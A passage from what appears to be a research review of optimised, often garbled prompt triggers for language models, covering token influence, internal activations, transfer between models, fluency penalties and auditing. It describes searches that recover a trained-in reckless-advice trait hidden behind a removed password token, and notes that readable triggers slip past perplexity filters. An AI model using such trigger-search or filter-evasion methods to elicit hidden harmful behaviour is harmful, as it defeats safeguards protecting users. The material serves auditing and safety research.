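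Ordinary sentences are just as sensitive. In the same tests on the Wikipedia passages that the triggers imitate, more than 99.5% of the passages could lose tokens without changing the exact continuation, and on average 61% of a passage was unnecessary. This is partly because the passages are about four times as long as the triggers, but 95% of them also had prunable tokens among the last ten. What remained after pruning often looked like a list of unconnected words. Shuffling the pruned text gave BLEU scores of 0.02, or 0.03 with the last token kept in place.

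This is the main evidence for the claim that garbled triggers exploit the model's normal way of handling text. It is good evidence that the effects of garbled triggers and ordinary text both depend on a few tokens, especially the last. It doesn't show that the model computes its answer the same way in both cases, because all these tests compare only inputs and outputs.

### Influence scores and rare tokens

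Exact continuations are a strict criterion, since one changed word counts as a failure. Melamed and colleagues use a graded measure in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (2025), the study of 17 open models described above. The influence score of a token is the KL divergence between the full prompt and the same prompt without that token:

sᵢ = KL(prompt ‖ prompt without token i)

One of the natural prompts for Pythia-1.4B is "Construct a web address for a book recommendation website." The search found this garbled equivalent:

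`onas books auored A gateway URL:** EzAzureongeOm orn Yorker OKnote?).`

These are the three tokens with the highest influence scores in each prompt:

| Rank | Natural prompt | Garbled prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `.` (4.00) | `?).` (3.68) |
| 2 | Construct (2.04) | URL (2.65) |
| 3 | book (1.74) | `:**` (0.77) |

The final punctuation has the most influence in both, followed by words about the content. This is typical. The top-ranked token has far more influence than any other, and most of the remaining tokens have very little. In models without chat training, the top-ranked token is most often punctuation. Nouns are most common at the lower ranks and in chat models. Models rely on punctuation and nouns in a similar way when responding to natural prompts.

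Final punctuation is influential partly because, without the full stop, the most likely next token is a full stop or more of the same sentence, so the output distribution changes completely. A high score therefore doesn't always mean that a token carries much of the prompt's meaning. An informative token can also get a low score. If "gateway" and "URL" supply similar information, removing one may change little because the other remains.

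The team also trained a small model on simple children's stories, with a vocabulary of whole words, to see which words a search would choose if it couldn't use fragments. The results are still unreadable. For "Tom was nice and they played together in the grass.", the search found a string of nouns, names and verbs that begins "Bee Squeak Dickie paw". The string contains "Tom", which had the second-highest score in the original sentence (7.65). In the garbled version, "Tom" isn't among the top three, while "Bee" scores 2.75. A word from the original prompt may therefore not play the same role when it appears in a trigger.

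Garbled prompts also differ from natural ones in how often they use each token. In ordinary language a few words, such as "the", are very common and most others are rare. One way to measure this is normalised entropy, the entropy of the token frequencies divided by the maximum possible for that number of different tokens. If four tokens are equally common, the normalised entropy is 1. If one of them accounts for 70% of a text and the others for 10% each, the normalised entropy is 0.94/1.39 = 0.68.

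The garbled prompts had a higher normalised entropy than the natural prompts, at 0.93 against 0.80 for Pythia and 0.90 against 0.71 for the children's-story model. The search spreads its choices more evenly over the vocabulary, so it uses more tokens that are rare in the training text. A rare token can still be informative. "URL" identifies the subject better than "a" does, partly because it is rarer.

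### What happens inside the model

Similar outputs could still come from different internal processing. *Unnatural language processing* (Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni, 2023) looked for such differences in two open OPT models, with 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters. The models had to complete facts, such as which continent a place belongs to. For continents, adding `Antarctica = sequelsStationrough` after the place's name worked better than adding "belongs to the continent of".

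Kervadec and colleagues recorded which units in the feed-forward layers became active. These layers make up a large part of a language model, and earlier research suggests that they store much of its factual knowledge. On a scale from 0 to 100, the overlap in active units was 33 to 66 between prompts of the same type, but 13 to 26 between human and machine-made prompts, or between machine-made prompts with and without real tokens. A simple classifier could tell any two types apart at any layer. They concluded that the models had developed a separate pathway for unnatural text as a side effect of training.

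They also looked at what else activates the units typical of each prompt type. Units typical of human prompts responded mostly to normal words, including function words and verbs. In the smaller model, those typical of AutoPrompt strings responded to programming terms such as "handler" and "iterator", or to numbers and symbols. Only four units in each model met the criteria for AutoPrompt strings, so this difference is based on little data. In the larger model, these units responded to many more ordinary words, and the overlap between types was also higher. The difference may shrink as models grow, but two small models aren't enough to establish a trend.

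Melamed and colleagues found similar differences in newer models. They used probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations. For each layer they did the following:

1. They recorded the activations at the last token of each natural and each garbled prompt.
2. For every feature, meaning one number in the activation vector, they computed the average over the natural prompts minus the average over the garbled ones.
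3. They kept only the few features with the largest differences and trained a classifier on them.

The probes distinguished garbled from natural prompts with high accuracy, even with very few features. Accuracy was close to chance when they compared natural prompts with other natural prompts, as expected. It was reportedly also close to chance for natural against random prompts, which is puzzling because random strings should be easy to recognise. In a different study, *Talking Nonsense*, Cherepanova and Zou (2024) plotted the final activations of LLaMA2-7B and found that natural, garbled and random prompts formed separate clusters.

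Another reason for caution about the probes is that they may partly be detecting differences in the final token. They use the activations at that token, and natural prompts tend to end in a plain full stop, while garbled ones can end in something like `?).` instead.

If garbled prompts depended on a separate pathway, deleting the features that distinguish them from natural prompts should disable them and leave natural prompts mostly intact. Melamed and colleagues expected the deletion to affect garbled prompts more, because those prompts are so sensitive to changes in their tokens. The researchers set the distinguishing features to zero, one layer at a time, and compared the ten most probable next tokens before and after. Deleting these features changed the predictions much more than deleting random ones did, but in most layers the effect was about the same for natural and garbled prompts.

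A feature can reveal where a prompt came from without being what makes that prompt work. Suppose a feature averages 2 after natural prompts and 5 after garbled ones (the numbers are invented). A probe can use this difference to tell the prompts apart. If the model also needs the feature to predict the next token, setting it to zero damages predictions after both kinds of prompt. Since zero is an unusual value for the feature in either case, a more specific test would set it to its natural average, 2, while the model processes a garbled prompt, and check whether the model still produces the same output.

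The difference between the two kinds of prompt also varies by layer. Converting each layer's activations into next-token predictions showed that chat models' predictions for the two prompts were similar in the early layers, different in the middle layers, and similar again in the last few. In some models, deleting features in those last layers did have a larger effect.

The evidence for different activations is fairly strong, but different words will activate different units anyway. The evidence for a separate mechanism is weak, and Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni seem to have moved away from the idea, since all three also co-wrote *Evil twins are not that evil*. Translation depends on whether readable words can produce the same output, and different activations don't rule that out.

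### How fragile are the strings?

Triggers can still be fragile, even though 76.4% of the tokens left after pruning have a harmless substitute. Cherepanova and Zou used GCG to find 20-token strings that make LLaMA2 and Vicuna chat models produce a given sentence, such as the opening of a Wikipedia article or a news headline. Deleting or replacing one randomly chosen token broke more than 70% of the successful strings, and changing two or more broke over 90%. Removing all punctuation broke 97%, but this often removes several tokens at once because many of the strings are full of punctuation.

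The two results are compatible because someone who tests each change can alter a trigger quite a lot, even though random changes usually break it. Rakotonirina and colleagues count a token as replaceable if at least one of 10,000 substitutes leaves the continuation unchanged. On average only about 300 do, so a random substitute would change the continuation about 97% of the time. Their deletion results are similar. If two or three tokens in ten can be pruned, a random deletion will remove a necessary token at least 70% of the time.

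The effect of deleting a token also depends on the task. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Discrete Prompts*, Ishibashi, Bollegala and colleagues (2023) deleted single tokens from AutoPrompt strings for judging whether one sentence follows from another. The effect on accuracy varied greatly between datasets. Choosing between a few labels is easier than reproducing a sentence word for word, so a prompt for it can probably be changed more and still work.

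Cherepanova and Zou also measured how much order their strings contain by computing how uncertain each token is given the token before it. This uncertainty was 13.35 for random strings, 13.08 for the searched ones and 12.06 for natural prompts. By this measure, the searched strings are about a fifth of the way from random to natural text.

### What a translator could use

Searched triggers are partly readable, but mainly to someone who already knows the output. The key tokens, which tend to indicate the subject, are the most useful to a translator. If the translation has to lead into the same sentence, the translator should probably keep the last token or find a close equivalent. The translator can drop prunable tokens, and has some freedom to replace fillers with words that make the text grammatical if they run the model after each replacement.

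Some triggers also contain clues to the kind of text they target. In the strings that Cherepanova and Zou found for Wikipedia sentences, tokens such as "wiki" and "Wikipedia" are common, although they never occur in the target sentences. Strings for news headlines sometimes contain "news" or "title". Direct copying plays a fairly small part, since on average only about two of the 20 tokens also occur in the target, and strings with more shared tokens weren't significantly more successful.

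Recognisable words can bring a model close to the target text even when the string fails. One unsuccessful string was meant to make Vicuna-7B produce a sentence about *Moskva*, the second and last studio album by the Russian pop group Glukoza. The string contains "Mosk", "zweiten" (German for "second"), "finishing", "Russian" and "Studio". Vicuna-7B responded with a sentence about *Moskva*, the second and final studio album by a Russian band, but named the wrong band. A translator could have written a readable request for the same information from those five words, and it might well have failed in the same way.

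A successful string is harder to explain. It made LLaMA2-7B write that Hennepin Avenue is a major street in Minneapolis, Minnesota:

`:::wiki henrainenska oktober!!! what Road in}}{\) Minnesota edit{{ Unity Jiri:[texte`

The readable words suggest a Wikipedia article about a road in Minnesota, but none of them identifies Hennepin Avenue. The "hen" at the start of "henrainenska" may help, but a translator who kept only the recognisable words would drop it.

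## What is lost when a trigger cannot be read?

The string that makes LLaMA2-7B write about Hennepin Avenue works whether or not anyone understands it, but understanding it matters more to an auditor, who checks a model for unwanted behaviour. Suppose an audit had found the string and the sentence about Hennepin Avenue were false. The auditor would want to know what the string means, whether real users would write anything like it, which other inputs lead to the same false sentence, and what to remove. Words in the string such as "wiki" and "Minnesota" hint at its meaning but don't help answer the other questions.

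Blocking the string is the quickest remedy, but it achieves very little. Rakotonirina and colleagues found that a trigger can have a great many near-copies that work just as well.

Knowing the exact text of a trigger isn't enough for an auditor to block the behaviour, because the text alone doesn't show what the model responds to. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) trained three open models to give reckless advice only when the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a user's message) contained a made-up password. Versions of the password with different capitals or added brackets still brought the advice back, and so did some wrong passwords. A filter that normalised the spelling before blocking the password didn't help. On OLMo, one of the three, the sentence around the password was enough without any password in it.

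### The case for natural inputs

In *Eliciting Bad Contexts*, Irving, Bloom and Korbak (2025) describe the auditor's general problem as follows. A model behaves well in context A, and the auditor must find a related context B in which it would behave badly. The auditor can easily check a candidate by running the model and reading the output, but finding one is hard, and they report that none of the approaches they discuss works yet.

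Too many strings count as solutions. Searches have forced models to produce chosen words with strings of ten tokens or fewer, so there may always be some context that leads to a bad output. A commenter on the post objected that the standard "no string may do this" is therefore meaningless. Irving and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They want bad contexts that aren't jailbreaks (inputs built to defeat a model's safety training), though they admit that the difference is hard to define. A reply under the post suggests asking whether the model is likely to misbehave on inputs that nobody designed to cause misbehavior.

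By that standard, a natural input is better evidence than a garbled one. To collect natural inputs, Bloom suggests identifying an internal feature linked to the bad behaviour, running many ordinary texts through the model, and keeping those that activate the feature. These texts are readable from the start, but they may look nothing like context A, so Bloom also considers searching for an input directly.

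*ContextBench* lists four reasons to prefer fluent triggers. They are more likely to occur in deployment, harder to detect, more revealing of the mechanism behind a behaviour, and more likely to represent a pattern that other inputs share. These assumptions motivate the benchmark, but it doesn't test them.

Fluent triggers are more likely to occur almost by definition, since fluency here means probability as text. But even a fluent string of ten tokens is extremely unlikely to occur word for word. A readable trigger helps an auditor by suggesting what similar inputs would look like. If a model gives wrong opening hours after a polite complaint about a late parcel, the auditor can try other complaints, other parcels and other degrees of politeness. This benefit depends on the trigger representing a wider pattern.

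Readable triggers are not always more revealing, either. In one of the benchmark's story tasks, a politician proposes a healthcare plan, and experts find it either "sound" or "rash". The search has to rewrite a sentence in the middle so that "rash" becomes more likely. One solution was:

`Quality had pictures with shingles indeed is predominance plus fever headache.`

This is nonsense, but it is easy to see why it works. Shingles and fever belong with the other kind of rash.

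Some prompts are easy to read, but reading them doesn't explain why they work. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) searched for fluent system prompts unrelated to the task, rejecting any that contained task-related words. On difficult science questions, the best of these prompts gave the 27-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5 an accuracy of 54%, against 41% for the best of seven standard prompts. Prompts made mostly of gibberish did about as well, at 55%, though they kept a little plain English to set the answer format, which may account for part of the gain.

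Coherent text did matter for the narrower target of making the model always choose option A. On the same questions, readable prompts achieved this 99.7% of the time and gibberish prompts 56.7%. For this target, however, Batorski and colleagues had asked for prompts about being first, so an attentive reader might have guessed their effect.

### What an unreadable trigger can prove

An unreadable trigger can still prove that a behaviour is reachable. If a developer believes training has made some behaviour inaccessible, one string that brings it back disproves that belief.

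Africa and Holmes used a search in this way to test their own method, which builds on inoculation prompting. In inoculation prompting, developers fine-tune a model on examples of an unwanted trait while the system prompt explicitly asks for that trait. The model then shows the trait mainly when the prompt is present, but users can type the same prompt. Africa and Holmes therefore replaced the English prompt with a new token, trained it to stand for the trait, and removed it from the model before deployment. The model still has the trait, in this case reckless advice on extreme sports or personal finance, but nobody can type the token that triggers it.

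Handwritten prompts suggested that this worked. The researchers tried 21 of them, including translations of the English prompt and malicious personas. On a danger scale from 0 to 1, even the most effective raised the score by no more than 0.02 above that of the original model. They then used GCG to look for system prompts of 20 typeable tokens, on versions of Qwen, Gemma and OLMo with 27 to 32 billion parameters. For each model and topic they ran one search on the original model, one on a version inoculated with the English prompt, and one on a version inoculated with the removed token. They tried all three resulting prompts on all three versions. The table gives the share of answers that contained believable dangerous advice, under whichever prompt was most effective:

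| Model and topic | Original model | Inoculated with English prompt | Inoculated with removed token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, sports | 4.5% | 78.0% | 70.5% |
| Gemma, finance | 11.0% | 60.5% | 52.5% |
| OLMo, sports | 15.5% | 75.0% | 41.5% |
| OLMo, finance | 8.0% | 50.0% | 24.5% |
| Qwen, sports | 15.0% | 21.5% | 4.0% |
| Qwen, finance | 3.5% | 69.0% | 5.5% |

The search brought the trait back on Gemma and OLMo, but not on Qwen. OLMo's finance advice is the clearest case of the search finding what people had missed, because no readable prompt had worked there. When the researchers rescored the earlier answers for believability, they found that a handwritten persona of a sports coach who scorns safety rules had also worked on Gemma.

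The comparison with the original model is essential because it may produce bad outputs too, so a string that produces one doesn't by itself show that training left something hidden in the model. Judged on danger alone, the original Gemma scored 0.94 on sports under the searched prompts, higher than the 0.75 of the version with the removed token, but most of the original's answers were too absurd for anyone to follow.

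The failure on Qwen is harder to interpret. For sports, the search barely brought the trait back even in the version inoculated with the English prompt, even though typing that prompt does. This result is therefore better evidence about the search than about the model. The finance result is more informative because the search succeeded on the English version and failed on the other version. But this was a single run, and another might have succeeded.

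All 18 strings in this experiment contained readable fragments requesting wrong or misleading advice, scattered among junk tokens. These fragments affected the conclusion, because they suggest that the search found another way to request bad advice rather than a substitute for the removed token. Measurements inside the models supported this, since no searched prompt came closer than the closest ordinary prompt to the internal state that the token produces.

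The remedy depends on which kind of trigger the search found. A substitute for the token would mean that the method had failed to cut off access to the trait. A plain request for bad advice is a more familiar problem, which an input filter might catch. If the triggers had been pure gibberish, success rates alone couldn't have distinguished the two cases. Nobody had to read the search's output to establish that the trait was reachable, but the legible parts made it easier to decide what to do about it.

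### Do readable triggers transfer better?

A trigger transfers if it has the same effect on a model other than the one used to find it. Transfer helps an auditor who can't run a gradient search on a closed model, and it would also be some evidence that the trigger reflects a general pattern.

Garbled strings are at a disadvantage when used on another model, because different models split the same text into different tokens. *Can discrete information extraction prompts generalize across language models?* points out that AutoPrompt can join word fragments into non-words such as "publishedtoon", which another model may split in different places.

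Many garbled strings still transfer to other models. Melamed and colleagues gave other models 100 evil twins found on Vicuna-7B and had GPT-4 rate, from 1 to 3, how well each response answered the original prompt. Gemini Pro received the top rating for 75 responses, GPT-4 for 62 and Claude 3 Haiku for 36. Vicuna-7B itself received it for 71, slightly fewer than Gemini Pro.

The test probably overstates how well gibberish transfers. The search started from GPT-4's readable guesses, and the results often kept words from them, such as "aerate soil". A capable model might answer correctly from those words alone. The researchers didn't check for this, for example by shuffling the words of the original prompts. GPT-4 was also one of the models tested, and it graded the responses.

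Duan and colleagues included shuffled text as a comparison. Their garbled passages beat it on all five models not used in the search, so something beyond the recognisable words transfers, although natural text transfers better. The garbled arithmetic problems worked better on these five models, which averaged 54%, than on the two used in the search, which averaged 31%. A model's capability may matter more than whether the search used it.

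Transfer also depends on model size, though the findings conflict on the direction. Melamed and colleagues ran their search on Pythia models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and measured how much each string's KL divergence grew on the other sizes. Strings transferred very well from larger models to smaller ones, but less well from smaller to larger. Results from RLPROMPT, the search that trains a small network to write prompts, seem to show the opposite. Its gibberish prompts for judging film reviews did about as well or better on larger models and clearly worse on smaller ones.

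Larger models are better at the task to begin with, however, so a fairer comparison is with the accuracy that the receiving model reaches with prompts found on it:

| Prompt found on | Used on | Accuracy | Accuracy with the receiving model's own prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT-2 (smallest) | GPT-2 Large | 75.4% | 88.1% |
| GPT-2 Large | DistilGPT-2 (smallest) | 65.5% | 72.2% |

By this measure, a prompt loses 12.7 points when moved to the larger model and 6.7 when moved to the smaller one, which agrees with the Pythia result. But the AutoPrompt study found a correlation of 0.6 between the size of the source model and the average loss of accuracy on other models, and gives no clear explanation for it, so the effect of size remains unsettled.

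The same study is the most direct test of whether readability itself helps. It used five-token prompts to retrieve facts, such as where a person was born, from 15 models released between 2018 and 2020. The prompts found on BERT, an early model from Google, were 81.7% real English words. When a second model, T5, chose among BERT's candidates, that share rose to 86.0%, and average accuracy across the 15 models rose from 26.9% to 29.5%.

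Other results in the study weaken this apparent evidence for readability. With GPT-2 as the second model, the share of real words was even higher, at 88.6%, but average accuracy was only 27.0%. Handwritten prompts, in which 99.4% of the words were real, averaged 22.0%, so the garbled prompts from BERT alone worked better across models than the handwritten ones. The researchers had also expected prompts that transfer well to be closer in meaning to the handwritten ones, but the best-transferring set was further from them than BERT's own. They conclude that none of the differences they observed has a proven causal link to transfer.

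These are older models, and tests on newer ones mostly use readable instructions, with equally mixed results. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) moved optimised prompts between current models and tested them on 559 chess puzzles. Performance improved for 31 of the 49 pairs of models, got worse for 16 and stayed the same for 2. Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were among the models that gained significantly from another model's prompt.

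*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) transferred optimised system prompts among 11 models on a task of judging whether one statement follows from another. The transferred prompts lowered accuracy by an average of 1.4 percentage points. About 90% of individual answers were the same as without the new prompt, so there may have been little effect to transfer.

Length may be part of the explanation. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) cut the worked examples in prompts down to what one model needed, then tested them on five others. The shortened prompts usually still worked, and those from Gemma 2 9B averaged 96.7% on the other models, but very short ones carried too little information. Searched triggers are usually short, so they could have the same problem whether or not they are readable.

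The unrelated but fluent prompts from Batorski and colleagues are a useful test because they are readable but don't describe the task. The researchers report that these prompts transfer poorly, but the worst failures come from changing the task rather than the model. A prompt found for medical questions on the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo 3 cut the same model's accuracy on school arithmetic from 90% to 14%. When prompts were moved from OLMo to one of two smaller models for the same task, they scored 1 to 5 points below the receiving model's own unrelated prompt in five of six cases, and 15 points below in the sixth.

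Africa and Holmes report the most recent transfer result for gradient-searched strings. Strings found on the Gemma version inoculated with English also brought the trait back in the version with the removed token, in 44% of sports answers and 41% of finance answers. This is an easy case for transfer, because both versions share an original model and a tokenizer.

None of these studies takes a garbled trigger and a readable one that work equally well on one model, then tests both on the same other models. That comparison would show whether translation improves transfer. The tokenizer problem is a reason to expect some benefit from ordinary words, but fluent text doesn't guarantee transfer.

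### Readable triggers and filters

Software can easily detect garbled text. A perplexity filter runs a language model over each incoming prompt and flags any that are too improbable. A filter with its threshold at the upper end of the normal perplexity range would stop the garbled "canine reading Bh triv" prompt from earlier but let its partly readable counterpart through.

Melamed and colleagues recommend such filters, along with automatic paraphrasing of prompts, to prevent misuse of evil twins. Africa and Holmes didn't test a classifier, but they expect an ordinary one to catch the strings that worked on Gemma and OLMo, because every string is highly irregular, asks directly for bad advice, or both.

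Making triggers readable removes the protection that filters provide against gibberish. This is partly an advantage for an auditor, because a trigger that gets past the filters could reach the deployed model. But it also makes a method for producing readable triggers more useful to an attacker than a method for producing unreadable ones. The prompts from Batorski and colleagues might be especially hard to catch, because they contain neither strange characters nor an explicit instruction to produce the behavior they cause. The researchers raise this possibility but leave it for future work.

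## Does penalising unnatural text during the search produce readable triggers?

The ordinary search produces gibberish partly because its loss doesn't measure how natural a prompt is. The simplest remedy is to add a term to the loss that penalises unnatural text. In most tests the penalty makes triggers more fluent, but people often still can't read them, or can read them but learn nothing about why they work.

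### The penalised loss

Let f(t) be the effect of a prompt t, for example the log-probability of the target answer or the activation of a neuron. The plain search looks for the largest f(t), which is the same as minimising −f(t). The penalty is the prompt's cross-entropy, the average of −log pᵢ over its n tokens, where pᵢ is the probability of token i. Multiplying it by a weight λ (lambda) and adding it to the loss gives

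loss = −f(t) + λ × (1/n) × Σ (−log pᵢ)

Setting λ = 0 gives the plain search. If f(t) is the log-probability of the answer and λ equals n, the second term is −log P(q) and the formula becomes the Bayesian objective described earlier. Other targets have no such natural value of λ. A neuron's activation, for example, isn't a probability, so no rule determines how much activation should offset one nat of cross-entropy, and researchers choose λ by trial and error. For the same reason, values of λ from different studies can't be compared.

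Three of the prompts that Thompson and colleagues found for the word "dog" show how λ changes which prompt scores best. The effect here is the natural logarithm of how many times more likely "dog" is than the next most likely word.

| Prompt | Effect | Cross-entropy | Loss, λ = 0 | Loss, λ = 1 | Loss, λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the "canine reading Bh triv" string | 4.62 | 9.84 | **−4.62** | 5.22 | 44.60 |
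| `canine not running is shown by 1. >The` | 3.24 | 5.34 | −3.24 | **2.10** | 23.44 |
| `animaux can range from those that can quickly rile your` | 1.13 | 4.54 | −1.13 | 3.41 | **21.58** |

Among these three, the garbled string scores best while λ is below about 0.3, the half-readable one scores best up to about 2.7, and the most fluent one scores best after that. But the most fluent prompt makes "dog" only about three times as likely as the next most likely word, compared with about 100 times for the garbled string.

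*ContextBench* prints this formula with a different sign, as −f(t) + (λ/n) × Σ log pᵢ. Minimising this version would reward gibberish, because the logarithm of a probability becomes more negative as a token becomes less likely. At λ = 1, the garbled string would score −14.46 and the fluent one −5.67. Maximising it would reward prompts with a weak effect. The original objective from Thompson and colleagues is to maximise f(t) minus λ times the mean cross-entropy, which is equivalent to minimising the loss given above. *ContextBench* also states that a higher λ produces more fluent text, so the sign is almost certainly a misprint. The evil-twins paper has the same error.

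### One run, many weights

The right λ varies from target to target, and Thompson and colleagues had no reliable rule for choosing it in advance. Their algorithm, Evolutionary Prompt Optimisation (EPO), therefore uses several values at once. In their experiments it kept eight prompts, one for each of eight values of λ between 0.1 and 10. Each round works as follows:

1. Make 32 variants of each prompt with single-token swaps, as in GCG, using the gradient of the penalised loss.
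2. Compute the effect and the cross-entropy of all 256 variants.
3. For each λ, keep the variant with the lowest loss, whichever prompt it came from.

A variant of a garbled prompt can thus replace a more fluent prompt among the eight survivors, and one variant can fill several places. Requiring the survivors to be different worked substantially worse.

The result is a trade-off curve, or Pareto frontier, of the prompts that no other prompt in the run beats on both effect and fluency. The user can then pick a readable enough prompt from it.

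How much weaker the readable triggers are depends heavily on the target. Thompson and colleagues ran EPO once on each of six neurons in Pythia-12B. For one neuron, the best prompt with a perplexity below 100 reached 84% of the highest activation in the run. For four others the figure was between 39% and 73%, and for the last it was 6%. These figures are rough because each comes from a single run, and results vary a lot with the random start.

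### The penalty on evil twins

Melamed and colleagues tested two ways of making their garbled twins more readable, using the same 100 prompts and the same model, Vicuna-7B. One added a fluency penalty to the loss, and the other left the loss unchanged but limited the search to tokens that occur in English text. All the searches in this comparison started from a prompt suggested by GPT-4, and the method whose result had the lower KL divergence from the original prompt won.

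The plain search beat the penalised one on 70% of the prompts. The penalised search was still useful, since it beat GPT-4's suggestions on 81%. The search with a restricted vocabulary beat the plain search on 56% of prompts, but the difference isn't statistically significant.

Neither change made the strings readable, as the results for "When were atomic weapons first used?" show:

| Search | Divergence of the starting sentence | Part or all of the result | Divergence of the result |
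|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 28.3 | `first ever atomic wsaporiffs` | 4.4 |
| Fluency penalty | 6.3 | `createdhöokercussionгда when atomic weapons född used` | 0.7 |
| English tokens only | 12.3 | `. enk Years first use ob atomic weaponsandal aws` | 2.4 |

The penalised search did best here, but it also had the best starting point. Each search started from one of five GPT-4 suggestions, chosen at random. This adds noise to any single comparison, but the noise should largely even out over 100 prompts.

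The last row shows why restricting the vocabulary doesn't help much. The restriction removes foreign scripts and odd symbols, so the string looks tidier, but it doesn't limit how the remaining tokens combine. These include plenty of word fragments from English text, which a search can join into non-words such as "weaponsandal".

Melamed and colleagues gave the penalty a weight of 0.05 and also tried weights from 0.01 to 1. They found a trade-off: prompts that were more probable as text imitated the original prompt less well. They call this "perhaps surprising", and it is, because the original prompts do well on both measures.

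### Faithfulness and scrutability

*Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* (Patel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes two criteria for an interpretable prompt. The criteria were designed for soft prompts, which people can read only by replacing each vector with the nearest real token.

Faithfulness means that the tokens accurately reflect the vectors. Patel and colleagues suggest three ways to measure it: the distance between each vector and its nearest token, the change in the model's outputs when the tokens replace the vectors, and the resulting change in task accuracy. Scrutability means that a person can understand the tokens. Patel and colleagues use perplexity under GPT2-XL, the largest GPT-2 model, as a stand-in for human judgement.

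A searched trigger already consists of real tokens, so it is perfectly faithful in this sense even if it looks garbled, and only its scrutability is in doubt. This definition of faithfulness is narrower than the one that matters for translation, because a string of tokens can reproduce an effect exactly even when readers can't tell from it what causes the effect.

To improve scrutability, they added a perplexity term to RLPROMPT, the method that trains a small network to write prompts. The task was to judge whether film reviews are positive or negative, and the model was DistilGPT-2:

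| Tokens | Weight on accuracy | Weight on perplexity | Accuracy | Sample prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0.81 | Role Owner Media Widget profoundly |
| 5 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.71 | Buffer Response Pattern Cache absolutely |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | Site Style Set Style : |
| 15 | 1 | 0 | 0.78 | a list of unrelated words such as "Platform" and "Weapons" |
| 15 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.69 | "Site", "Manager" and "State", each repeated several times |
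| 15 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | "Options" followed by "Info" over and over |

The evidence for a trade-off is the fall in accuracy of nine or ten points when perplexity had a small weight. That is a large loss, given that the resulting prompts are no easier to understand. They have nothing to do with films, and most of their words come from computing. The drop to 0.50 is not evidence of the trade-off, because accuracy had no weight in those runs and guessing between two labels achieves 0.50.

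The penalty did somewhat better on a second task, rewriting restaurant and shop reviews in a different style. It replaced non-words such as "Ggrated" with real words such as "description", but the prompts as a whole still didn't make sense, and the score for preserving the reviews' content fell by about 10%. When Patel and colleagues doubled the penalty's weight from 0.5 to 1, the search only lowered perplexity and made no progress on the task.

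They had also planned to test the penalty on PEZ. But on a set of yes/no reading questions, PEZ reached only 38% accuracy, the same as with no prompt, while a soft prompt reached 62%. They concluded that PEZ had failed to converge and did not pursue the test.

### When fluency and accuracy rise together

An earlier study, *Toward Human Readable Prompt Tuning* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2022), found no conflict between the two goals. Its method, FluentPrompt, moves the prompt's vectors along the gradient, adds random noise, and snaps each vector to the nearest real token. The noise shrinks over time and helps produce varied prompts. The loss combines task error with the improbability of the prompt. The experiments used GPT-2 Large and three tasks: film reviews, Amazon product reviews and news topics.

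For ten-token prompts, a small fluency weight of 0.003 improved both measures on all three tasks:

| Task | Accuracy without penalty | Accuracy with penalty | Log-perplexity without penalty | Log-perplexity with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 87.6% | 88.9% | 13.8 | 9.9 |
| Amazon reviews | 75.3% | 86.4% | 14.3 | 10.4 |
| News topics | 74.6% | 76.4% | 15.0 | 10.1 |

Log-perplexity is the same as cross-entropy, so these values can be compared with the earlier ones. The average of 9.9 is about as high as the value for the "canine reading Bh triv" string (9.84), although a different model computed that one. The penalty made the prompts less extreme, but they were still gibberish. Shi and colleagues report the weight of 0.003 because it worked best of the five they tried, and it was also the smallest. The results therefore don't show that a penalty strong enough to make ten-token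 prompts readable would also raise accuracy.

The 11-point gain from the penalty on Amazon reviews is large mostly because the search failed without it. The unpenalised search averaged 75.3%, slightly below the 75.8% that the model achieved with no prompt.

The best five-token prompts are stronger evidence for FluentPrompt. For film reviews, it found `Kubrick, "The Shining`, which had a perplexity of 13 and an accuracy of 87.5%. The comparison method, which had neither the noise nor the penalty, found a garbled string with a perplexity above a million and an accuracy of 87.6%. Results were similar for product reviews and news topics, so readable prompts of this length can match garbled ones in accuracy.

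But `Kubrick, "The Shining` doesn't ask the model to do anything. Shi and colleagues admit that their prompts carry little meaning and that none of them describes the task. They suggest that such prompts work partly because the words belong to the right subject, such as films or products, and partly because of calibration. GPT-2 tends to give a higher probability to whichever label word was more common in its training text, and a good prompt cancels out this bias. Given only the neutral sentence "This is a movie review", a well-calibrated model should give "positive" and "negative" equal probability. Prompts that made the model divide its probability more evenly in this test tended to be more accurate, with correlations of 0.61, 0.75 and 0.43 on the three tasks.

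Calibration may explain why `disappointing.` followed by blank lines and a quotation mark scored 84.4% on film reviews. The word might offset a tendency in the model to answer "positive". A reader would probably think the prompt pushes the model towards negative answers, and wouldn't guess that this could reduce a bias.

To test their explanation, Shi and colleagues searched for prompts with good calibration and a suitable subject, without using any correct answers. These prompts reached 88.2% accuracy on film reviews, close to the results of the search that used correct answers. This supports the idea that the two properties matter, at least for GPT-2 and simple labelling tasks.

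### Why low perplexity is not meaning

Perplexity measures how predictable a text is, and the easiest way to make text predictable is to repeat a token. As an invented example, suppose the first "Info" in a 15-token prompt has a loss of 9 nats, the second 3, and each later one 0.1 because the pattern is now predictable. The average is 13.3/15 = 0.89 nats per token, a perplexity of 2.4. Normal 12-token snippets average 3.7 nats per token, so a search that minimises cross-entropy will favour the repetition over almost any real sentence.

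*ContextBench* deals with this by accepting only prompts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9 nats. The lower limit excludes most repetition, but the upper limit is loose, since 9 nats corresponds to a perplexity of about 8,100. Another of the "dog" prompts, `canine not running="{{ shown standing1. > The`, has a cross-entropy of 8.8 on Pythia-12B and would pass if the benchmark's model scored it similarly.

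Within a sensible range, cross-entropy reflects how natural a text sounds. When people rated the fluency of a sample of the benchmark's texts, their ratings had a correlation of 0.94 with low cross-entropy. But text can sound natural without being informative. In 8 of 20 sampled story tasks from the benchmark, EPO simply inserted the target word into the sentence it was rewriting, and GCG did so equally often without any fluency penalty. Filtering out the target word would prevent this shortcut, which a fluency penalty is not designed to do.

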